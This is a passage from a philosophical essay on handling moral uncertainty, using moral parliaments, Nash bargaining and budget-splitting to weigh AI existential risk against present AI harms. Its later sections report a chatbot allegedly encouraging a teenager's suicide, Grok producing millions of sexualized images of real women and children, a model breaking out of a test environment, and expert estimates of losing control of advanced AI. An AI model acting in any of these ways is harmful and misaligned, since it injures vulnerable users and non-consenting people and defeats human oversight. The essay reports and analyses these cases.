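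The lottery gives large groups a reason to listen to small ones. Under ordinary majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. If 49 votes carry a 49% chance of winning, the majority will want to offer a concession. But a real lottery would occasionally pick an option that hardly anyone supports, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as if the lottery were real, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice, but Clara's delegates are imaginary, so she can stipulate that they keep believing in the lottery.

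Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts both, which favours the curry. The other 20% goes to an absolute ban on pork, which allows either of the other dishes. Under *My Favourite Theory*, the rule of following whichever theory you find most probable, she should order the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Their prediction is plausible, but it is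 still a guess because the example doesn't specify how strongly each view ranks the dishes.

My Favourite Theory also depends on how you count theories, as Clara's case showed. If you are 90% sure of utilitarianism but split that credence equally among ten versions of it, each version gets 9%, and a 10% credence in egoism makes egoism your favourite. In a parliament, the 90 utilitarian delegates can vote together whether they belong to one party or ten.

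If all of Clara's delegates vote for their favourite programme, Present beats Safety by 55 votes to 45. But the delegates think they face a lottery, and the table compares that lottery with Joint.

| Theory | Delegates | 45% chance of Safety, 55% chance of Present | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 30 | 451.1 | 500 |
| Person-affecting view | 25 | 6.65 | 7 |
| Rights-based view | 30 | 7.3 | 8 |
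| Heritage and virtue | 15 | 6.8 | 8 |

The rights-based figure, for example, is 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 10 = 7.3. All four groups do better with Joint, so they can agree to support it, and it wins unanimously.

Clara also has to stipulate that her delegates keep their promises. If everyone else votes for Joint, the rights-based delegates could raise their expected score from 8 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 by switching to Present, and the total view's delegates could raise theirs from 500 to 650 by switching to Safety. If every group switched, they would be back with the lottery, which they all like less.

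Keeping delegates ignorant can hurt the minority that the lottery is supposed to protect. Suppose two theories have 55 and 45 delegates, and the larger group's best offer would give the smaller one 40% of what it wants. The smaller group refuses because it believes it has a 45% chance of getting everything, but it then loses the vote and gets nothing.

Newberry and Ord think parliaments find compromises more easily than averaging does. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 6 on both. Averaging picks the compromise only if each theory has between about 44% and 56% of the weight, which depends on both credences and the choice of scale. A parliament with equal numbers of delegates picks it on any scale, because both sides prefer it to an even lottery between A and B, which is worth only 5.5 to each.

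They add that some parliaments could choose a compromise that averaging would never pick, such as one worth 5 to each theory. If delegates care only about expected scores, their own voting rule doesn't produce that compromise, because it helps only with compromises that delegates prefer to the lottery, and here both sides would rather have the lottery.

### What large stakes can still buy

Multiplying all of Clara's total-view scores by a million would not change the result. The total view would still have 30 delegates, and they would still value Joint half as much as Safety. A theory in which she had 1% credence would get one delegate, however high the stakes are on that theory.

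But delegates can trade votes to gain influence on the issues that matter most to them. Suppose the committee must also decide whether to ban the police from using facial recognition. The rights-based delegates value a ban 20 points more than no ban. Everyone else slightly prefers no ban, so the rights-based delegates expect to lose by 70 to 30. The total view's delegates offer to vote for the ban if the rights-based delegates will vote for Safety. If they accept, Safety wins by 75 to 25 and the ban wins by 60 to 40.

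The rights-based delegates have good reason to accept. If each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, they expect 5.5 points from the AI programmes and 12 from the ban, a total of 17.5. If they had supported Joint and fought alone for the ban, they would have expected 8 and 6, a total of 14. The total view's delegates raise their expected score from about 500 to about 750. So a theory's delegates can get their way on existential risk with 30% of the seats if they concede on other issues.

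The total view's delegates need something to offer in exchange for votes, though. On their view, almost every policy has some effect on the long-term future, so they are rarely indifferent and have few votes they can easily trade away. Other delegates who know how badly they want Safety can also demand large concessions for supporting it, and the person-affecting delegates may make the rights-based group a better offer.

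### Inconsistent choices

The trade over facial recognition works only if the committee decides both issues together. It can get Safety and a ban if it bundles them, but gets Joint and no ban if it votes on them separately. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has a great deal of power over existential safety, even if no one's moral views change.

A parliament can also contradict itself, as real electorates sometimes do. Suppose Clara has equal credence in three theories, which rank three projects as follows.

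| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Asteroid defence | Vaccines | Archives |
| Second | Vaccines | Archives | Asteroid defence |
| Worst | Archives | Asteroid defence | Vaccines |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer asteroid defence to vaccines, two thirds prefer vaccines to archives, and two thirds prefer archives to asteroid defence. If Clara follows these majorities, someone could charge her a small fee for each switch until she is back to the project she started with and has less money.

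Newberry and Ord describe a major theoretical defect in the moral parliament. If it handles each decision separately, it may make a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than another series it could have chosen. If it handles a lifetime's decisions together, the problem disappears, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They suggest holding a session for decisions that have serious moral stakes and fairly clear options, which is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement. They also think some inconsistency of this sort is almost unavoidable if the parliament is to avoid fanaticism.

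### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, do without voting and use a formula from economics, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. They start from a *disagreement point*, which is what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution*, in the version they use, is the option *a* with the highest value of

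(*u*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (*u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − *d*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × (*u<sub>n</sub>*(*a*) − *d<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>*p<sub>n</sub>*</sup>,

where *u* is a theory's score for the option, *d* is its score for the disagreement point, and *p* is the credence in the theory. Only options that leave no theory worse off than the disagreement point are eligible. The formula multiplies the theories' gains, so an option that gives any one of them no gain gets a total of zero. Multiplying one theory's scores by a million raises every option's total by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Clara therefore doesn't need a common scale.

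Suppose the disagreement point gives each theory the lowest of its three scores. Safety then brings no gain on the person-affecting and rights-based views, and Present brings none on the other two, so both get zero and Joint wins. Suppose instead that no programme gets any money if the talks fail, and every theory scores that outcome at 0. The solution is then a lottery with about a 28% chance of Safety and a 72% chance of Joint. Clara's credences and scores are the same in both cases, so the different results come only from what is assumed to happen if the talks fail.

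Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points and find none uniquely compelling. The bargaining is imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Some disagreement points also allow fanaticism. Suppose that, for a theory with 1% credence, failed bargaining is no worse than letting the other theory decide, but that for a theory with 99% credence it is more than 100 times as bad. The bargaining solution is then to do exactly what the 1% theory recommends.

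They show the effect of bundling with the example of Jenny, who has two choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, but funding extinction risk work is much better than helping homeless people. Under the common-sense theory, helping homeless people is slightly better than funding extinction risk work, but killing the one is much worse than letting two die.

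If Jenny considers the choices together, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers them separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both theories. Existential risk does well when the choices are considered together because the theory that gives it the most weight gives little weight to the other choice, so the bargain can settle that choice in the other theory's favour.

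### Dividing the money

Jenny's grant can go to only one cause, but a philanthropist can usually divide a budget. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks it is natural for her to give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to fighting climate change.

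The methods discussed so far rarely give that answer. My Favourite Theory sends everything to global health. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar spent on the cause it favours is worth 5 and a dollar spent on the other cause is worth 1. A dollar's average value is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for global health and 2.6 for future generations, so averaging also sends everything to global health.

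Nash bargaining can produce the 60–40 split, but only if each theory's score rises in proportion to the money. If the first theory is averse to risk, so that its score rises with the square root of the money, global health gets only about half. The theory's representative accepts less than a proportional share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

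Lloyd's solution is to treat each theory as the owner of a share of your resources, which can include time as well as money. Each theory can spend its share as it likes or trade with the others. If one theory mainly recommends that you do climate research and another mainly recommends that you give to global health, the first can trade some of its money for some of the second's share of your working hours.

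Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a similar proposal called Moral Marketplace Theory. They describe Jane, who is giving away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and the view that creating people is gravely wrong. If each theory's representative spends half the money, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both representatives would rather buy malaria nets than achieve nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets. The representatives therefore start from a proportional split but depart from it whenever they can all gain.

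Clara's committee is in a similar position. The total view and heritage would put their combined 45% share of its budget into Safety, and the other two theories would put their 55% into Present. If scores rise in proportion to spending, this split scores the same as the 45–55 lottery on each theory. Putting the whole budget into Joint would score higher on all four. If Joint were not available, the committee would keep the split.

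When Clara can't divide something, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals her credence in it. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. There is nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three coauthors finds that plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option the lottery would be most likely to select, which in this case is not pushing the man.

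They also answer the problem of bundling by proposing that you should consider all the plans you could actually decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the grant together, so she should bargain over both, but she needn't try to settle a complete plan for the rest of her life, because she can't decide on one now. This is a reasonable answer for one person, but a committee can choose how much to put on its agenda, so its members may still disagree about what to bundle.

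### Is a proportional share the right share?

Some very large donors already give in roughly this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised billions of dollars through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation divides its resources among several outlooks it finds plausible, a practice known as *worldview diversification*.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism, on which preventing existential catastrophe is hundreds of times more cost-effective than fighting poverty, and 40% credence in a person-affecting view that gives priority to poverty. If this person maximizes expected choiceworthiness, all the money goes to existential risk, even if their credence in total utilitarianism falls to 1%. If the two views bargain instead, existential risk gets 60% of the money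 at the higher credence and about 1% at the lower one. Plant adds that, under bargaining, everyone should give something to the long-term future, since nobody should be certain that it doesn't matter.

In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) defends diversification as a safeguard against human error. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness might suit ideal agents, but real people often fail to spot the flaw in a clever argument. A single mistake can ruin the whole effort if they put everything into the option with the highest calculated value, but it affects only one share if they divide their resources among imagined subagents, each guided by one credible outlook. This also protects unfamiliar causes from people who would dismiss them for sounding strange. Chappell claims only that it is hard to be confident that any alternative would do better, not that this is the best possible method.

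This is a good argument against relying entirely on one calculation, but it doesn't show that shares should match credences. A cautious person could just as reasonably give each credible outlook the same amount, or set a minimum for each and then average. Chappell admits that the allocation is somewhat arbitrary, and isn't sure how to make it respond to stakes without letting one outlook dominate the rest.

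Strict proportionality can also waste money. If Clara allocates 30% of the budget to the total view, that share goes to existential safety even after researchers have run out of useful ways to spend it, unless the view's representative finds another use for it. If her credence in the total view is 1%, existential safety gets 1% of the budget even when a little more money would remove a large danger. Averaging handles both cases better. It can also justify dividing a large budget, because each extra dollar for a cause usually does less good than the last.

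Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that people who want to split their donations may be thinking of these diminishing returns. They point out that Nash bargaining instead favours splitting because splitting avoids moral risk. As a result, Nash bargaining treats a 60–40 split as no better than a lottery that gives the first cause a 60% chance of getting everything. They doubt that many donors who split would be just as happy with the lottery. Lloyd is not so sure that treating the two as equally good is a mistake.

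Splitting resources can give the worst result on every theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine ten giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, with floodwater rising. There are enough bricks to block one shaft completely, but if you divide them between the shafts, all the animals die. Similarly, an asteroid defence system with 45% of the parts it needs might be useless. Bargaining between representatives avoids this, because they would not accept a split they all consider the worst option. In the mineshaft case, they agree to leave both shafts open, which saves six giraffes and 12 canaries.

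Another problem Plant raises is that the imaginary representatives are certain of their own theories. They would therefore support research in moral philosophy only if they expected it to win them a larger share, not to find out which theory is true. This is odd in a method for people who are unsure what is right.

It is also unclear whose budget should match the credences. Chappell thinks society as a whole should diversify rather than put everything into speculative work for the long-term future, even if that work seems to have the highest expected value. But if society neglects a credible cause, a single donor may do the most to correct the balance by giving only to that cause. If Clara thinks existential safety should get 45% of what the world spends on AI policy, she still has to find out what share it gets now before she can say where her committee's next dollar should go.

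### A simulated parliament

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a tool that lets people try out these methods. Its 19 hypothetical charitable projects range from treating tuberculosis to preventing existential catastrophes. Users fill a parliament with delegates who represent different worldviews and choose how it decides.

The tool describes each worldview by the importance, from 0 to 1, that it gives to various features of an outcome. These features fall under five headings:

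- **Beneficiaries:** how much humans and different kinds of animals matter.
- **Population:** how much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon, or will exist in the more distant future.
- **Type of effect:** whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones.
- **Type of value:** how much weight to give to pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice.
- **Risk:** how far to accept risk in trying to do good.

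Each project has a matching profile and a *scale*, which is how much good it would probably do if it succeeded and you valued all of its effects fully. The tool combines these with the project's chances of failing, backfiring or succeeding spectacularly to score it under each worldview.

Rethink Priorities then built a parliament to represent the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. About two thirds of the delegates were therefore utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. The parliament chose among nine of the projects, three each for global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks.

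| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly towards catastrophic risks |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of causes |

The shrimp project, which improves conditions on shrimp farms, does well because it helps enormous numbers of animals, so its stakes are very high on any view that gives shrimp much weight. Averaging treats shrimp in much the same way as it treats future people. In this tool, ranked-choice voting always gives the whole budget to one project, because delegates rank projects rather than ways of dividing the budget. Some of the splitting of the budget under the other methods comes from an assumption that extra money does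 less and less good, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption.

Facts about projects can matter as much as the method. One of the 19 projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to win safety legislation. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, yet no worldview ranks it first. When Rethink Priorities tested it in a parliament that represented all worldviews equally, it did poorly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting. After they made its scale ten times larger, averaging and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

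Nash bargaining responded because a larger scale for one project raises that project's score relative to other projects *on the same theory*. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same factor has no effect on the bargaining. A larger future doesn't change the scores of theories that give no weight to future people, so someone whose favourite theory is a person-affecting one would still ignore the Cassandra Fund under My Favourite Theory. Approval voting tends to reward projects that many worldviews favour, and making a project much better according to a few of them may win it no new approvals.

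The exact allocations are not very reliable. Rethink Priorities built the tool mainly for teaching, and chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. They found it hard to agree on the numbers. When they gave the Cassandra Fund a 10% chance of success and no risk of doing harm, about half the worldviews ranked it first even at a fairly modest scale. The survey also records which view people identify with most, not how unsure each person is. We can learn little about people in general from a parliament of effective altruists, since very few people are utilitarians.

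Deontology fits the tool especially badly. The tool models a Kantian as someone who gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, cares only about justice and equity, and is very averse to risk. It then scores projects by how much they promote what this Kantian cares about. But Kant's duties mostly limit what people may do, and someone can respect every right without spending money to promote respect for rights. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that deontologists may care about what is permissible rather than what is valuable, and may behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament. A delegate who thinks a project violates someone's rights might refuse to trade at all.

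The differences between the methods are more informative than the allocations, because they appear even when the delegates and projects are the same. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, the team behind the tool, said in answers to questions online that it was striking how much the method mattered. One of them said the right choice of method depends on what kind of community people want to be and which democratic ideals should govern its decisions. Another had become much more inclined towards "very significant diversification across cause areas" after seeing how easily small changes in belief led to different conclusions.

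### Could a parliament give survival absolute precedence?

Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament with the right rules can reproduce almost any method. If the largest party decides everything, the parliament is equivalent to My Favourite Theory. If delegates honestly score every option on a common scale and the highest total wins, it is equivalent to maximizing expected choiceworthiness. So a parliament can put existential safety first by a wide margin, though lexical priority is harder to achieve.

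Suppose Clara had 51% credence in a theory that gives existential safety lexical priority. Under simple majority rule, the theory's delegates would win every vote, so the parliament would also give existential safety lexical priority. My Favourite Theory would give the same result, perhaps at a much lower credence. Newberry and Ord's version could too, because the option with the most votes wins in the end, and the theory's delegates would accept a compromise only if they expected it to make humanity safer than the lottery would. In all these cases, the lexical priority comes from the theory rather than the voting procedure. None of the four theories in Clara's table gives existential safety lexical priority.

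Nash bargaining can't easily include such a theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each theory scores options on an ordinary numerical scale, where a large enough chance of a smaller good can make up for a small chance of losing a greater one. A theory that gives survival lexical priority rules out such trade-offs, as does a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. Lloyd considers it a significant disadvantage that Nash bargaining can't include some serious versions of deontology.

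Lloyd's property rights approach can include these theories because it does not use the Nash solution to settle trades. (Kaczmarek and colleagues do use it, and for simplicity consider only theories with a suitable numerical scale.) A theory that gives survival lexical priority would spend its whole share of the budget on existential safety and trade everything else it owned for more. But even if Clara had 99% credence in that theory, the other theories would own 1% of the budget and could spend it on people alive today, even though the same money would have made extinction slightly less likely.

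## How much weight is left for present AI harms?

Whether 1% of a budget would be anywhere near enough for the people AI systems harm today depends on what those people can claim and from whom.

### Two recent cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had had sexualized conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Garcia argued that the companies were liable, even without proof of negligence, for failing to prevent harm from minors' foreseeable use of the product. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to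 settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The filings contain no admission of liability, and no trial has established whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

The other case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 41% of these posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which suggests a total of about three million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*,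 that total also includes images of men and children.

EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual or intimate content since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A picture that merely puts a woman in a bikini may fall outside the ban.

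Consequentialists count the distress of the people in the pictures and the decades of life that Setzer lost. These harms are as bad on the total view as on the person-affecting view, and the two views differ only in what else is weighed against them. On both, a death linked to a chatbot is as bad as a death from malaria, so the cost of preventing each matters.

Duty-based theorists also ask who did the harm and whether the victim agreed. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the *AI Act* through the European Parliament, said that the purpose of nudification apps is to humiliate, degrade and objectify. This is close to Kant's complaint about treating a person merely as a means. The complaint applies even if the woman never finds out about the picture, whereas a utilitarian would have to look for some further bad effect. A contractualist will add that a million users' combined enjoyment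 cannot outweigh one woman's humiliation, just as the football fans' combined enjoyment cannot outweigh Jones's pain.

A virtue ethicist would look at the people who make and use these products. Nolan mentions experts who think that chatbots' human-like manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds with them. If a company keeps these features because they make it hard for lonely teenagers to leave, it is exploiting those teenagers, even if most of them come to no harm. Someone who cares about the civilization we have inherited might worry most about people losing trust in photographs, or about a society that relies on machines to keep its children company.

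### What absolute precedence would demand

If existential safety had lexical priority, none of these victims could be helped as long as the same resources could further reduce existential risk. Suppose $1 million could either prevent ten deaths like Setzer's or lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction would save only 0.008 present lives in expectation, but lexical priority would require us to spend the money on it. There would then be another way to reduce the risk, such as one more telescope to look for asteroids or one more underground refuge. The victims could get help only if helping them happened to reduce existential risk too, or if the options were exactly tied on existential risk.

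The best argument for this position builds on Leech's point that almost every other good depends on survival. Unlike extinction, an injustice that a society neglects today can still be put right later.

One could also argue that a rule without exceptions would protect us from human weakness. People sympathize more with identifiable victims than with a small change in a probability, so politicians who are allowed to trade safety for other things will find a reason to do so every year. An absolute ban on torture similarly protects us from officials who readily think of emergencies to justify it.

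The first argument shows that survival is valuable because of what it makes possible, which is a poor reason to give up all those things for slightly better odds of survival. Food makes everything else in a family's life possible too, but a family with enough to eat does not spend the rest of its income making its food a little safer. Some present harms are also irreversible, and no later reform can help Setzer. The argument about weakness is better, but it supports a protected minimum budget for existential safety, not the whole budget.

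### What a finite weight leaves over

Giving present AI harms some weight doesn't guarantee their victims much money. Suppose a foundation gives existential safety nine times the weight of present AI harms. If each doubling of spending on either cause brings the same extra benefit, the foundation should spend a tenth of its money on present harms. If the benefit instead rises with the square root of spending, so that returns diminish more slowly, present harms should get only about 1.2%. If returns didn't diminish at all, present harms should get nothing, because every dollar would do nine times as much good when spent on existential safety.

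In practice, returns probably diminish for both causes, and some ways of helping victims are cheap. A foundation that could save several teenagers by paying for a few months of product testing might do so even if it cared far more about preventing extinction.

Some measures also serve both aims, like the Joint programme that Clara's delegates agreed on. If companies had to report serious incidents, regulators could learn when a chatbot encouraged self-harm and when a model broke out of a test environment. Jarovsky notes that on the day the nudification ban began, a grace period also ended for providers of generative AI already on the EU market, who must now mark its output in machine-readable form. These marks may help victims of deepfakes and make it harder to use AI to deceive a whole electorate.

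Some measures still serve only one aim, such as age checks and the removal of fake nude pictures for present harms, or research on controlling a superintelligence for existential risk. Someone has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Funders, developers and states

Private funders have the most freedom to choose what they fund. On most duty-based theories, a donor who gives everything to AI safety does not wrong the women in the Grok pictures, because the donor did not injure them and has no special responsibility for them. Consequentialists allow less freedom, since they think the donor should give wherever the money does the most good. It may be best for different funders to specialize.

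A company that injures people cannot choose between causes in this way. Suppose it learns that its chatbot is encouraging some teenagers to harm themselves, and that it can spend $10 million either on fixing the chatbot or on research into keeping future AI under control. Even if the research would save more lives, the company must deal with the chatbot, because otherwise it would be doing the harm, not just allowing it. Similarly, a carmaker that discovered faulty brakes could not leave the cars on the road and donate the cost of the recall to road safety research.

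A consequentialist might accept such a trade in principle, but should worry about a rule that let every company excuse the injuries it causes by pointing to the good it does. The company can also avoid the choice by withdrawing the product. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. Even this needed care, because lawyers for the families worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect children who had come to depend on the chatbots.

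Developers of advanced AI also have a duty not to impose a risk of extinction on everyone else. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, wrote in response that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

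Fear of competitors could justify carrying on, at least to a consequentialist. If a careful company's participation lowered the overall risk from 11% to 10%, it would save 80 million living people in expectation. But the same reasoning counts against participating if doing so speeds up the race and raises the risk by a percentage point. The company is also badly placed to judge which is true, because it has a financial interest in continuing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public that November.

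A rights theorist can object to the lack of consent even if the company's estimate is right. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued partly that private companies should not make such a decision alone. A developer has a duty to give its users a safe product and a separate duty not to endanger everyone else without their consent, and meeting one does not excuse neglecting the other.

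States owe their citizens both protection from catastrophe and justice for the injuries they suffer. They can fund AI safety by raising taxes or by spending less on roads or farm subsidies, so they don't have to take the money from help for deepfake victims. The nudification ban probably costs the public little, since companies bear most of the compliance costs. Legislative time and political goodwill may be scarcer than money. McNamara said the package containing the ban also extended some of the AI Act's deadlines, so a package that helps one group can also make another wait.

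A state that closed its courts to deepfake victims to spend slightly more on existential safety would fail in a basic duty. But justice does not have lexical priority either. Many countries suspended jury trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a government could reasonably do so again if an AI system threatened to kill everyone within months.

### Do the two aims compete?

Critics often argue that talking about existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is doing now. This could mean that the public stops caring about present harms, or that governments, researchers and donors neglect them.

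There is good evidence against the first claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how different accounts of AI's risks affect what people worry about. The study consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Concern about present problems remained high even after people had seen dramatic warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, adds that the warnings also made people more worried about catastrophe. So they seem to have added one worry without displacing the other. In a post quoted in the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes says that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead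 of doomsday scenarios.

But the experiments measured individuals' worries, and a person can easily worry about two things at once, while a regulator with 20 investigators cannot assign all of them to two problems at once. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

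The critics can point to some large sums and prominent events devoted to existential risks from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists among its examples an international summit that the British prime minister convened in 2023 to address these risks, and more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on them. A minister who spends a week preparing for such a summit has less time to deal with discrimination in welfare software. Companies may also find it convenient to discuss a distant superintelligence instead of a product that is harming people today.

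However, to show that existential risk diverted these resources, the critics would have to show that the resources would otherwise have gone to people whom AI is harming. The donor might have given the money to a university or kept it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem for the claim that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT may instead have caused the interest and investment, and these may have made people more worried about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could distract from present harms, but notes that companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

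Regulators have acted on present harms in the meantime. The EU passed its nudification ban, and the US Federal Trade Commission has investigated how chatbots affect children and teenagers. These actions don't show what regulators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The critics' claim about institutions is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against their claim about the public.

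Talking about present harms may help people who care most about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also say that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization. That may have begun to change. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of attention after Coxon resigned. But evidence about what moves people to act doesn't establish which harms are most important.

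### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The two aims would compete much less if present harms contributed to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems may make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual *decisive* picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

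Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can easily hack household devices and use them to attack power grids. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody knows which news to believe, so governments cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

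The story shows how disruptions could make one another worse. For example, a blackout is more dangerous in a country where people don't trust the emergency broadcasts. But a collapse has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, and the argument is weakest on this point. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but the world also recovered from it, and most of the scholars Rozendal mentions think that even a small group of survivors could well rebuild.

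Kasirzadeh proposes two kinds of oversight for both dangers. Separate bodies would monitor different sectors and share what they learned, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the development of the most advanced AI. This division makes sense even for someone who doubts that small harms could end civilization, because the sector bodies would also catch many injuries to individuals.

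The argument helps the victims less than it first appears to. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Mass disinformation plausibly makes societies more fragile, but it is hard to see how one teenager's death does. If Setzer's claim depended on a connection to a future collapse, the company could answer it by showing there was none. Anyone who thinks the company owed him something even without that connection must give some weight to present harms for their own sake.

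### How likely is catastrophe?

For people who count only the living, the weight left for present AI harms depends heavily on the probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that he personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

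Nolan compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. It should have been lower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The answers evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded, so these numbers are not measurements of the risk.

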